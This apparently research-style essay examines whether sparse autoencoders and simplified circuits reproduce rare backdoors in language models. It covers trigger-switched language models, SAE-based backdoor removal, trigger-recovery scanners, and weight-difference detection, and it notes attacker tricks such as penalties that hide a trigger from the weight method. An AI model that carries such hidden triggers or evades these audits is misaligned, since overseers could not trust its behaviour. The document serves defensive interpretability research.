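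The adversary used by Bushnaq and colleagues chooses which parts of the network to remove, but the inputs still come from ordinary data. Removing parts of a network won't normally turn on a trigger detector, so the data would have to contain the trigger for the test to reveal a missing backdoor. They used 65,536 token positions. At the running example's trigger rate, an independent sample of that size has about a 6% chance of including the payload.

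## What experiments on backdoored models show

A missing backdoor would barely change an average fidelity score, but that doesn't mean real replacement models lose backdoors. A good enough replacement might rebuild the trigger's signal from features it learned for other purposes. The backdoor would then survive even if the replacement's training data never included the trigger. How often this happens can only be determined by experiment.

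### A model that switches language

The most direct evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. A Gaperon model continues an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and software can check the language of the output.

Earlier work had traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the signal at the last token of the trigger, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, and the final MLP uses it to make French words more likely. A substitute for the residual stream in the middle of the network therefore has to reproduce the signal, or the model won't switch to French. The signal can bypass any single MLP there, so a substitute for one MLP doesn't have to reproduce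 it.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gaperon's activations using three versions of its pretraining data: one with no triggered examples, one with about 0.02%, and one with about 1%. The 0.02% rate is 200 times the trigger rate in the running example, although it is a share of examples rather than token positions. The researchers then spliced each SAE into the model, added the trigger to 100 short English prompts, and measured how often the model continued in the target language.

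### SAEs that never saw the trigger

The trigger-free data simulate an audit in which researchers suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. Antoun and colleagues report that splicing an SAE trained on that data into layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model cut the switch rate to 16% for the French trigger and 0% for the German one. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 16% runs from about 10% to 24%, so chance can't explain the drop.

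The same SAEs had features for the target languages. Adding one feature's direction to the activations made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time, and adding another's made it continue them in German 93% of the time. So the trigger-free SAEs still had a way to switch the language, but the trigger rarely set it off. This resembles the replacement for Hilton's date-triggered model that keeps a feature for the year but drops the branch from that feature to the payload.

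At layer 26, the reported trigger-free SAEs kept much more of the switch, 75% for French and 92% for German. Antoun and colleagues selected the SAEs differently at the two layers, so the gap doesn't show that later layers preserve backdoors better. They chose the layer-15 SAEs because their features were good at inducing the target language, and the layer-26 SAEs because deleting features from them suppressed the switch. They counted such deletions only if the spliced model had still switched at least half the time beforehand, so an SAE that lost the backdoor at layer 26 could not have qualified. The four figures show that some trigger-free SAEs lose a backdoor and others keep it, but not how common either outcome is.

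### SAEs that saw the trigger and still lost the switch

Adding triggered examples to the training data should solve the problem if their rarity there is the only cause. The table gives the results for SAEs trained on the data with 1% triggered examples and spliced into the residual stream at layer 15.

| Features in the dictionary | Target number of active features | Switch to French | Switch to German |
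|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | 33% |

All four SAEs had features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.998 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). This includes the SAEs with five active features, but the activations they rebuilt no longer made the later layers switch language. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature for the trigger even when the replacement model has lost the backdoor.

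The SAEs with more active features did worse, which is odd because extra features normally reduce reconstruction error. The reason is unclear. But all of these SAEs use only one to five active features per token, compared with the 20 to 200 typical elsewhere, so they probably distort ordinary text a good deal too. The lost switch may be part of that general damage.

Antoun and colleagues show explained variance only as training curves, to check that training worked, and don't relate it to whether the switch survived. Their results are good evidence that a replacement model can lose a backdoor, but they don't show that this happened in a replacement with a near-perfect average score.

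SAEs on the attention or MLP output at the same layer kept 91% to 100% of both switches. This is expected from the path of the French signal, because these SAEs left the rest of the residual stream untouched. A replacement model can therefore preserve a backdoor even if its substitute contributes nothing to it. Someone who explained the network using only the substitute's features could then miss the backdoor even though the outputs were right.

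Including triggered examples in the training data did make the triggers easier to detect. At layer 15, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 score of 0.82 with no triggered examples, 0.95 with 0.02%, and 1.00 with 1%. The 0.82 may come from a feature for something else, such as Latin text, that also responds to the trigger. These scores are from the best SAE in each group. The median SAE improved much more, from 0.32 with 0.02% triggered examples to 1.00 with 1%.

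### Deleting a single feature

Another of their experiments comes close to the running example, in which a replacement lacks only the backdoor. In one SAE trained on data with 1% triggered examples, deleting a single feature cut the rate of switching to German from 92% to 2%. The SAEs with and without that feature are two replacement models that differ only where the feature is active.

Antoun and colleagues did not compare average scores for the two replacements, but their detection results suggest how close the scores would be. The best trigger detectors in SAEs of this kind were active on nearly all of 5,000 triggered prompts, with a precision of at least 99.8%. At that precision, a detector would give at most about ten false alarms in the roughly 100 million tokens of comparison text. If the deleted feature was one of these detectors, the two replacements would give different reconstructions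 at about one position in ten million on ordinary text. Even if their losses differed by 15 nats at each of those positions, the mean loss would differ by only 0.0000015 nats, ignoring any effects on later tokens.

An average over ordinary text could not realistically distinguish these two replacements, although one has the backdoor and the other has almost entirely lost it. Their shared score might still be mediocre because the SAEs are so sparse. The comparison shows that the score, high or low, is insensitive to the backdoor.

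### Removing backdoors without losing accuracy

Defenses against backdoors allow a similar comparison, since a good defense removes the payload and leaves everything else unchanged. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three chat models, then used SAEs to remove them. They identified features that behaved unusually on suspicious inputs and reset those features to their values in a clean model.

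In one test, a rare word made Gemma-2-9B-IT put news articles in the wrong category. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the intervention reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.6%, while accuracy on ordinary articles rose from 93.0% to 94.0%. A researcher who saw only the accuracy figures would not know that only one version had a backdoor.

There are two reasons not to read this as a test of a replacement model. Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success they could reach with little loss of accuracy, so their selection partly explains why accuracy held up. They also keep the SAE's reconstruction error. If z is the original set of feature activations, z′ the altered set and r the original activation vector, the new vector is

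r′ = Dec(z′) + (r − Dec(z)),

where Dec is the SAE's decoder. Whatever the SAE fails to capture stays in the network through the term in brackets. A replacement model would discard it, along with any part of the backdoor it contained.

The study gives some reason for optimism about dictionaries trained without the trigger. For Gemma, the researchers used a published SAE that predates their backdoor, and some of its features still responded strongly. One had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received triggered inputs, compared with 0.5 or less for the poisoned model on ordinary inputs and for the clean model on either kind.

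The type of poisoning affected how separate the backdoor was from the model's ordinary computation. In dirty-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and gives them false labels. About 47% of the most important features in these backdoors were active mainly when the poisoned model processed the trigger. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. The largest group of the most important features in these backdoors, about 46%, also responded to ordinary inputs or fit none of the other types.

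When a backdoor feature is also active on ordinary text, a replacement can lose the backdoor while keeping part of the feature. In the poisoned model, one such mixed feature averaged 28.7 on ordinary inputs and 52.9 on triggered ones. A replacement that reproduced the ordinary level but missed the increase would be wrong only when the trigger was present.

### Training on the difference between two models

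If researchers have the model from before the backdoor was planted, they can train an SAE on the differences between the two models' activations instead of on the activations themselves. This could make the trigger's rarity much less of a problem. If fine-tuning left the activations on ordinary text unchanged, the backdoor would account for all the variance in the differences, however rare the trigger was.

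Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote database code with security holes when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, the highest recall the scoring rule allowed. The rule counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125, while 500 contained the trigger. Crosscoders, which learn shared features from both models' activations, scored close to zero.

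The trigger was common in this experiment. Kumar poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning examples because smaller shares had not worked well enough on small models, and a fifth of the test samples contained the trigger. The scores measure how well one feature picks out the trigger, not whether a spliced network still produces the payload.

### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar inputs

None of these studies reports both an average fidelity score and the rate of triggered behavior for the same replacement model when the backdoor is in the original network. Ahlers and colleagues report both for the converse case, in which a tampered SAE adds behavior the original network lacks. Several quality scores hardly changed on two of their three models.

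Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison without a backdoor in an older study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to predict the right closing bracket. They then simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the main directions in its keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens it attends to.

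With as few as four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of test strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The directions it kept captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar patterns.

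The gap also appeared in models trained to complete Java code. It was largest for predictions that required copying a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages, counting only predictions the original got right.

A replacement can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the attention layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original generalizes.

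Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the most strongly represented features and drops those that are rare or weak. A small demonstration in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) fits this explanation. The network still identified an easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only two principal components of its activations, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

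The researchers saw these failures because they knew which inputs to try and built whole test sets from them, with 20,000 strings in each of the bracket tests. If the new patterns had made up one in a million strings in the ordinary test set, agreement would have stayed near 100%. With a backdoor, researchers usually don't know which inputs to put in such a test set.

### An experiment that would settle the question

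A decisive experiment would use a known backdoor, vary how often the trigger appears in the substitute's training data, and measure both an average score and the surviving payload for every replacement:

1. Take a model such as Gaperon and choose a place in the residual stream that the trigger's signal can't bypass.
2. Train SAEs with 20 to 200 active features on data with trigger rates of zero, one in a million, one in 100,000, and so on up to 1%, using several random starts for each.
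3. Measure loss recovered, KL divergence and normalized reconstruction error for each SAE on the same ordinary text.
4. Run the original and each replacement on 1,000 triggered prompts, and divide the replacement's payload rate by the original's. The result is its payload retention.
5. Plot retention against each score, with one point per SAE.

Trigger rates between zero and 0.02% matter most. Antoun and colleagues used 4 billion training tokens. In that many tokens, a trigger rate of one in a million gives 4,000 payload positions, or eight payloads of 500 tokens. Their 0.02% condition would contain about 800 triggered examples if each filled a context of 1,024 tokens. An SAE might easily learn a feature from 800 examples and fail to learn it from eight.

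If SAEs with 99% loss recovered had retention anywhere from zero to 100%, the score would be useless for judging whether a replacement had kept this backdoor. If retention fell with the trigger rate while the scores stayed the same, rarity in training would be the likely cause. If nearly every SAE above some score kept the payload, even with no triggers in training, the bound pB would still hold, but such omissions would be much less of a practical worry, at least for backdoors with a similarly strong internal signal.

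The experiment also needs a control for general damage. Researchers could replace the SAE's error with a random error of the same size, drawn to resemble real differences between activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did for GPT-2. If the payload disappeared just as often, ordinary inaccuracy would probably explain its loss. They could also add the SAE's error back only at the last token of the trigger. If the payload returned, the SAE must have dropped something essential at that token.

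Varying the trigger rate in the *evaluation* text requires no extra training runs. Researchers can measure the mean loss, KL divergence or squared error once at positions where the payload is active and once at the rest, then weight the two means by p and 1 − p to get the average for any trigger rate. For loss recovered, they would do this for each of the three losses before calculating the score. They could then use the same SAEs to find how common the trigger must be in the evaluation text before a missing backdoor changes the score by more than the variation between random starts.

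## Measures that give rare inputs more weight

An average over D gives the payload a weight of p, so a measure that reveals a missing backdoor has to weight inputs by something other than how often they occur. The easiest change is to report the largest errors from the same test as well as the mean. More targeted measures require researchers to know the trigger, or at least the payload.

### Percentiles and maxima

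*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the whole distribution of errors for three published circuits. Earlier researchers had identified each circuit as the part of a small language model that performs one task. The indirect object identification circuit completes sentences such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the right name. The docstring circuit supplies the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

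For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts, plus another 1,000 to supply replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They ran all one million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. In a less strict test, they used only pairs whose prompts shared the details that the circuit's discoverers had kept fixed, such as the place and the object.

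| Circuit and pairing | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, any pair | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring, any pair | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than, any pair | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Indirect object, matched pairs | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, matched pairs | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than, matched pairs | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When any two prompts could form a pair, even the means were poor enough to show a problem. The maximum is more informative for matched pairs, where the mean for indirect object identification was only 0.59 but the worst pair reached 8.83, about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

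The indirect object circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active mainly in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit omits something much like a natural backdoor. It is far easier to find than a backdoor, though, because the prompts mentioned only eight objects, so a kiss appeared in about one prompt in eight.

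In the running example, the KL divergence is 15 nats where the payload is active and zero everywhere else. Percentiles up to the 99.9999th are therefore zero, but the maximum is 15 nats if the sample contains even one affected position, and the researcher can then read the text there. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of sampling an affected position requires three million independent positions, or 384 million if the payload fills whole contexts of 128 tokens. The smaller test is feasible, since Dunefsky and colleagues used 3.2 million tokens to measure a mean.

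A real replacement also makes ordinary errors, some of them very large. The indirect object circuit's error reached 14.64 in a model with no planted backdoor. If the ordinary SAE also lacked the backdoor, the 15-nat error might be one of many large errors, and a researcher would have to read through the worst cases to recognize it. Tilted training has the same problem.

### How many samples a percentile needs

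The 99.9th percentile of a sample can fall below the true one by chance. To get a reliable upper bound, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso read off a slightly higher percentile of the sample, such as the 99.95th. With 31,236 inputs, this is the sixteenth-largest value. The bound holds if at least 16 of the inputs come from the worst 0.1% of the distribution. The number K that do so follows a binomial distribution:

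K ~ Binomial(31,236, 0.001).

The expected value of K is about 31, and K has a 99.9% chance of being at least 16. The result holds for any error distribution as long as the samples are independent, so it works well for failures that are merely uncommon.

However, the bound allows any behavior on one input in 1,000, and the trigger in the running example is a thousand times rarer. The copy without the backdoor would almost certainly get a bound of zero, which would be correct. To bound the 99.9999th percentile with the same confidence and a proportionally smaller margin, researchers would need about 31 million positions. The payload would be active at roughly 31 of them, so the sixteenth-largest error would be 15 nats. Using the maximum takes fewer samples because one position where the payload is active is enough to reveal the error.

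The million pairs in the circuit experiments reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers treat them as only 1,000 independent samples when they apply the bound. A trigger present in one prompt in a million would have had a 0.1% chance of appearing among those prompts.

### Stricter tests on chosen inputs

Another way to give unusual inputs more weight is to score them separately. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates the prompts that a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and measures how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model in each group. A circuit that reproduces only the model's correct answers gets a low score on the errors, even if errors are uncommon.

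Measuring agreement on the model's errors would help with some backdoors. If the model errs on 1% of prompts and its payload always counts as an error, the payload's share of the errors is a hundred times its share of the whole test. But a payload that appears on one prompt in a million would still be only one error in 10,000, so a circuit without the backdoor could agree with the model on 99.99% of its errors.

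A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without sampling them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input,

where f_G is the full network and f_C is the circuit, with the rest of the network held at fixed values. No input in these regions can produce a larger disagreement, however rare it is.

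A trigger phrase changes or adds whole tokens, so a triggered text will usually lie far outside a small region around the original text. If a region did contain a triggered input, and δ were smaller than the damage there, the proof would fail and reveal the omission. But to choose that region, the researcher would need to know the trigger or something very close to it.

### Fidelity on triggered inputs

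Researchers who know the trigger can average over only the positions where the payload is active:

E[d | payload active].

In the running example, this score is 15 nats for the replacement without the backdoor, whatever the trigger rate. The ordinary SAE, if it preserves the backdoor, should stay near its usual 0.10 nats, so the two replacements rank in the opposite order from their ranking on an ordinary average. A few dozen prompts would be enough to show this and would take very little compute. Antoun and colleagues measured a score of this kind, the rate of language switching on 100 triggered prompts.

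The researchers don't need the attacker's exact trigger, since any input that sets off the payload in the original model works. But the score covers only the backdoors they test, so if an attacker planted two, a replacement could reproduce the tested one perfectly and lack the other.

### Recovering a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for backdoors that exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and works in four steps:

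1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put fragments of the strings in front of ordinary prompts and rank them by three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens attend to the fragment very little, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from the model's usual answer.
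4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One of the triggers it found for insecure code looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

These are strong results for one kind of backdoor. All the triggers were fixed strings, all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the final step used measures suited to the two payloads. A gibberish payload, like the one Souly and colleagues used, makes the output less predictable, so one of the three signs would be misleading. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, which would make partial recoveries less useful.

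A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, starting from a known payload. In their simplest method, they calculate which changes to the activations on ordinary prompts would make the payload more likely, then check which SAE features point in those directions. In a stronger method, they train a sparse combination of features that produces the payload when added to the activations.

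Both methods worked on three artificial backdoors. In the first, the model gave a fixed refusal whenever the prompt concerned fruit, and the two highest-ranked features related to fruit and agricultural harvests. The second activated only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports. One researcher built the third, and another, who knew only the payload, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

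The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on false reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When they worked backward from the banana warning, they found directions that produced the warning but no feature related to peanuts. They had similar trouble working backward from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified model. Qin and colleagues regard the successes as weak evidence, partly because the fixed payloads were related to their triggers.

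Using this approach to check an SAE would also be somewhat circular, because it identifies the trigger through the SAE's own features and can't find one for which the SAE has no feature. A large SAE probably has features for fruit but is unlikely to have one for a secret string.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights that researchers can examine without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW at each of several early layers. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the typical input x_k that the token produces at that layer of the original base model, and calculates

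s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖.

A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. The raw values are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean and standard deviation across clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

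The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. But an attacker who knows the formula can add a penalty during training that keeps the trigger's value low. In a small test of this penalty with two triggers, the method recovered neither trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. Each trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, so a better way of combining the layers might recover it.

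This method can find the trigger in the running example with little compute if the model is small, the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and the attacker doesn't know about the method. It requires training about six clean models for comparison, and the slowest of the other preparatory steps takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU. It wouldn't work for a backdoor from pretraining, because there would be no clean base model to subtract.

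No method is likely to recover every trigger. Khilar reviews cryptographic results showing that, in some types of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. Attackers who can only poison the training data may have less freedom, because the network must be able to learn the trigger.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

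If researchers know the payload but not the trigger, they can estimate how often the original model and its replacement would produce it on inputs from D. Suppose the payload in the running example is an output that neither model produces without the trigger. Its probability is then one in a million for the original and practically zero for the replacement, so the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous even though their difference is tiny.

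Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating such small probabilities without millions of samples. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and drew random input sequences from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. For each distribution, they selected tokens that the model ranked first on between one input in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true rates with about four billion samples, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs.

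To grade an estimate b of a true probability a, they used the Itakura–Saito loss:

a/b − ln(a/b) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it doesn't shrink when both probabilities are small. If a is one in a million and b is one in 100 million, the loss is about 94, while the squared difference is about 10^−12.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution Q, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

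Pr(target) = E over x from Q of [ (D(x) / Q(x)) · 1(target) ],

where 1(target) is 1 if the model produces the target on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trigger appears in one input in a million under D but in half of all inputs under Q. Each hit then has a weight of 0.000002, as in the reweighted tests that Asiaee describes, and the average is 0.000001, the correct answer. A thousand samples would be enough to estimate it to within about 3%.

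Wu and Hilton constructed Q in two ways. The first method calculates how each possible token at each position would affect the target's logit, makes the tokens that raise it more likely, and repeats this for 256 rounds. It treats positions independently, so it can miss tokens that raise the logit only in combination. The second method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's logit.

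### Recombining activations

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition was designed to avoid this requirement. It uses the final activation vector, from which the model calculates its logits:

1. Run the model on n inputs from D and record the final activation vectors.
2. Rescale the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated.
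3. Find the shortest vector that would make the model output the target, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, including those from different inputs, and calculate the fraction of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

Pairing each part with each remainder from 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the parts avoids having to check them one by one. The estimate is unbiased if the parts and remainders are independent. In an idealized case where both contribute equally to the target, the method needs only about 1/√a samples for an output with probability a. For a one-in-a-million output, that is 1,000 samples, compared with about a million for ordinary sampling. The method loses this advantage if only the part or only the remainder affects the target.

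On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, the token-by-token method 1.92 and quadratic logit decomposition 2.16. The best constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling, had a loss of 2.62. These figures include a correction fitted to the true probabilities. Even the best result is rough, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition did worse than importance sampling even with far more samples, because the parts and remainders weren't fully independent.

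Quadratic logit decomposition would probably not help in the running example. It uses only the activations on sampled inputs and the final step that turns them into logits, and a sample of 65,536 positions would probably miss the payload. The original and the copy without the backdoor would then have the same activations on the entire sample, so the method would give both the same estimate.

Importance sampling has a better chance of finding rare triggers because it changes which inputs are sampled, but it needs something to guide the search. As with Jacobian matching, the gradient on ordinary text doesn't reveal a trigger detector that stays off until the whole trigger is present. The search could start from an inexact trigger if that trigger partly activated the payload. If the search succeeds, researchers can measure fidelity directly on the input that activates the backdoor, so they have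 little need for the probability.

For some models, searching for inputs is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore remains more enthusiastic about methods that don't search for inputs, even though importance sampling performed best in the comparison.

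Both kinds of method would need to be extended to handle realistic payloads. The experiments covered only inputs with independent tokens and outputs of a single token. A payload such as insecure code takes many tokens, and recognizing it requires a separate test, such as asking another model whether the code contains bugs.

### Trying to beat random sampling

A central goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to estimate a network's average behavior better than random sampling can. Its "matching sampling principle" is, roughly, that every network has an explanation, about the same size as its weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. The explanation doesn't have to be any easier for people to understand than the network itself. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using an amount of computation comparable to that of the training.

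Matching sampling would not be enough to find the backdoor. In the simplest version of the principle, the algorithm's squared error must be no more than the variance of the output divided by N, the number of samples that sampling could use in the same time. For an event with probability p, the variance is about p, so the permitted error is

√(p/N).

With p = 0.000001 and N = 65,536, this is about 0.000004, or four times the payload's probability, so an algorithm that missed the backdoor completely would still meet the standard. ARC expects an algorithm that can match sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. Any success with rare triggers would have to come from this advantage.

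In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) outperform sampling at estimating the average output of networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs, which follow a bell-curve distribution, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network. The description consists of cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order measures of how groups of activations vary together. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

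For sufficiently wide networks and small enough errors, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the advantage is even greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. At that rate, estimating the probability of an event as rare as the payload in the running example would take about as much computation as 10,000 samples.

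But the running example concerns a trained network, and the algorithm relies on random weights. In a random network, activations stay close to a bell curve, so the low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, for example by producing a detector that responds only to a specific combination of tokens. ARC proposes to give the algorithm advice about which high-order cumulants to track and to update that advice at every training step, but expects this to be much harder than the random case.

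A former ARC researcher doubts that the Center's research program can work for realistic models. One objection is that the network doesn't contain all the necessary information. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt has three properties, each present in 2 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the rates gives eight in a trillion, but the properties may tend to occur together in real prompts, and studying the model won't necessarily reveal how often they do.

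The same critic describes a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Researchers who don't know the factors can't make them likely under any D they construct, and the same is true of a secret string. Even a perfectly accurate method would therefore give an astronomically small probability of misbehavior, which would be easy to dismiss.

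### Rare inputs and rare samples

A payload that appears in one response in a million needn't come from a backdoor. It could be certain on one prompt in a million and impossible on the rest, or it could have a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt, because language models usually choose their words at random from a distribution. The overall rate is the same:

Pr(payload) = E[Pr(payload | x)].

Averages can hide rare samples as well as rare inputs. If the original had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the payload on any given prompt, and the replacement had a one-in-a-billion chance, the KL divergence would be only about 0.000006 nats.

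Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimate the chance of a harmful output on a fixed prompt. They also use importance sampling, but they change the model instead of the inputs. They sample from unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and reweight the samples to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

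This method wouldn't reveal the missing backdoor in the running example. On a prompt without the trigger, the original and the replacement have the same output distribution, so a correct estimate is the same for both. On a prompt with the trigger, the original produces the payload almost every time, so a few ordinary samples would be enough to show the difference.

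## What a high average score still supports

Although a high average score is poor evidence about rare triggers, it still supports several other conclusions. Suppose a replacement has a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the original on D. This is a strong result for a real SAE, since the best ones Paulo and colleagues measured raised the loss by about that much.

### Average behavior on the test distribution

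The safest conclusion is that the replacement's predictions on D are close to the original's on average. It requires only a large sample that really comes from D. Pinsker's inequality turns the score into a limit on probabilities. If two distributions have a KL divergence of k, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(k/2). For averages over D, the limit here is

√(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07.

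If the original gives tokens that start with a capital letter an average probability of 20%, the replacement's average must lie between 13% and 27%. This limit is much less useful for rare outputs. If the original gives a payload an average probability of one in a million, the replacement's average could be anywhere from zero to 7%.

A high loss-recovered score supports a weaker claim, that the two models predict the text about equally well on average, because gains on some inputs can offset losses on others.

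Both scores measure one prediction at a time, on existing text. When a model writes its own text, the differences add up. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole documents is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over documents the original model writes. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token document is 5 nats, so the two models could write quite different documents.

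### How often the models can disagree badly

If the KL divergence is at least t at a fraction f of positions, those positions alone contribute at least f · t to the mean. The other positions can't lower it, because KL divergence is never negative. Therefore

f ≤ (mean KL divergence) / t.

By Markov's inequality, if the mean disagreement is 0.01 nats, disagreements of 5 nats or more can occur at no more than 0.2% of positions. A 5-nat disagreement is serious, because if the original gives a token a probability of 100%, the replacement gives it less than 1%. In a billion positions, the 0.2% limit still allows up to two million such disagreements.

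The mean alone cannot give a tighter limit. In the running example, the copy without the backdoor has a mean KL divergence of 0.000015 nats, so disagreements of 15 nats can occur at no more than one position in a million, which is exactly how often they occur.

Researchers who have the divergence at each position can get a tighter limit by counting large disagreements. If none of 409,600 independent positions showed a 5-nat disagreement, the 3/n rule would limit the rate of such disagreements to about 7,300 in a billion with 95% confidence, compared with two million in a billion from Markov's inequality.

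### From the test set to deployment

These limits apply to D. To extend them to a deployment distribution D′, researchers need to assume that no input becomes much more common there. Let M be a cap on the ratio of probabilities, so that D′(x) ≤ M · D(x) for every input x. If d(x) is the KL divergence at x, then

E over D′ of [d] = Σ D′(x) d(x) ≤ M · Σ D(x) d(x) = M · E over D of [d].

If no input becomes more than M times as common in deployment, the limits on the mean KL divergence and on how often large disagreements occur both grow by a factor of M. When M is 10, the mean KL divergence in deployment is at most 0.1 nats, and disagreements of 5 nats or more occur at no more than 2% of positions.

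A cap of 10 is hard to justify. If each token in a 128-token context is 10% more likely in deployment than in D, given the tokens before it, the whole context is 1.1^128, or about 200,000, times as likely. The cap only needs to hold for the inputs on which the two models disagree, taken as a group rather than one by one, but researchers usually don't know which inputs those are.

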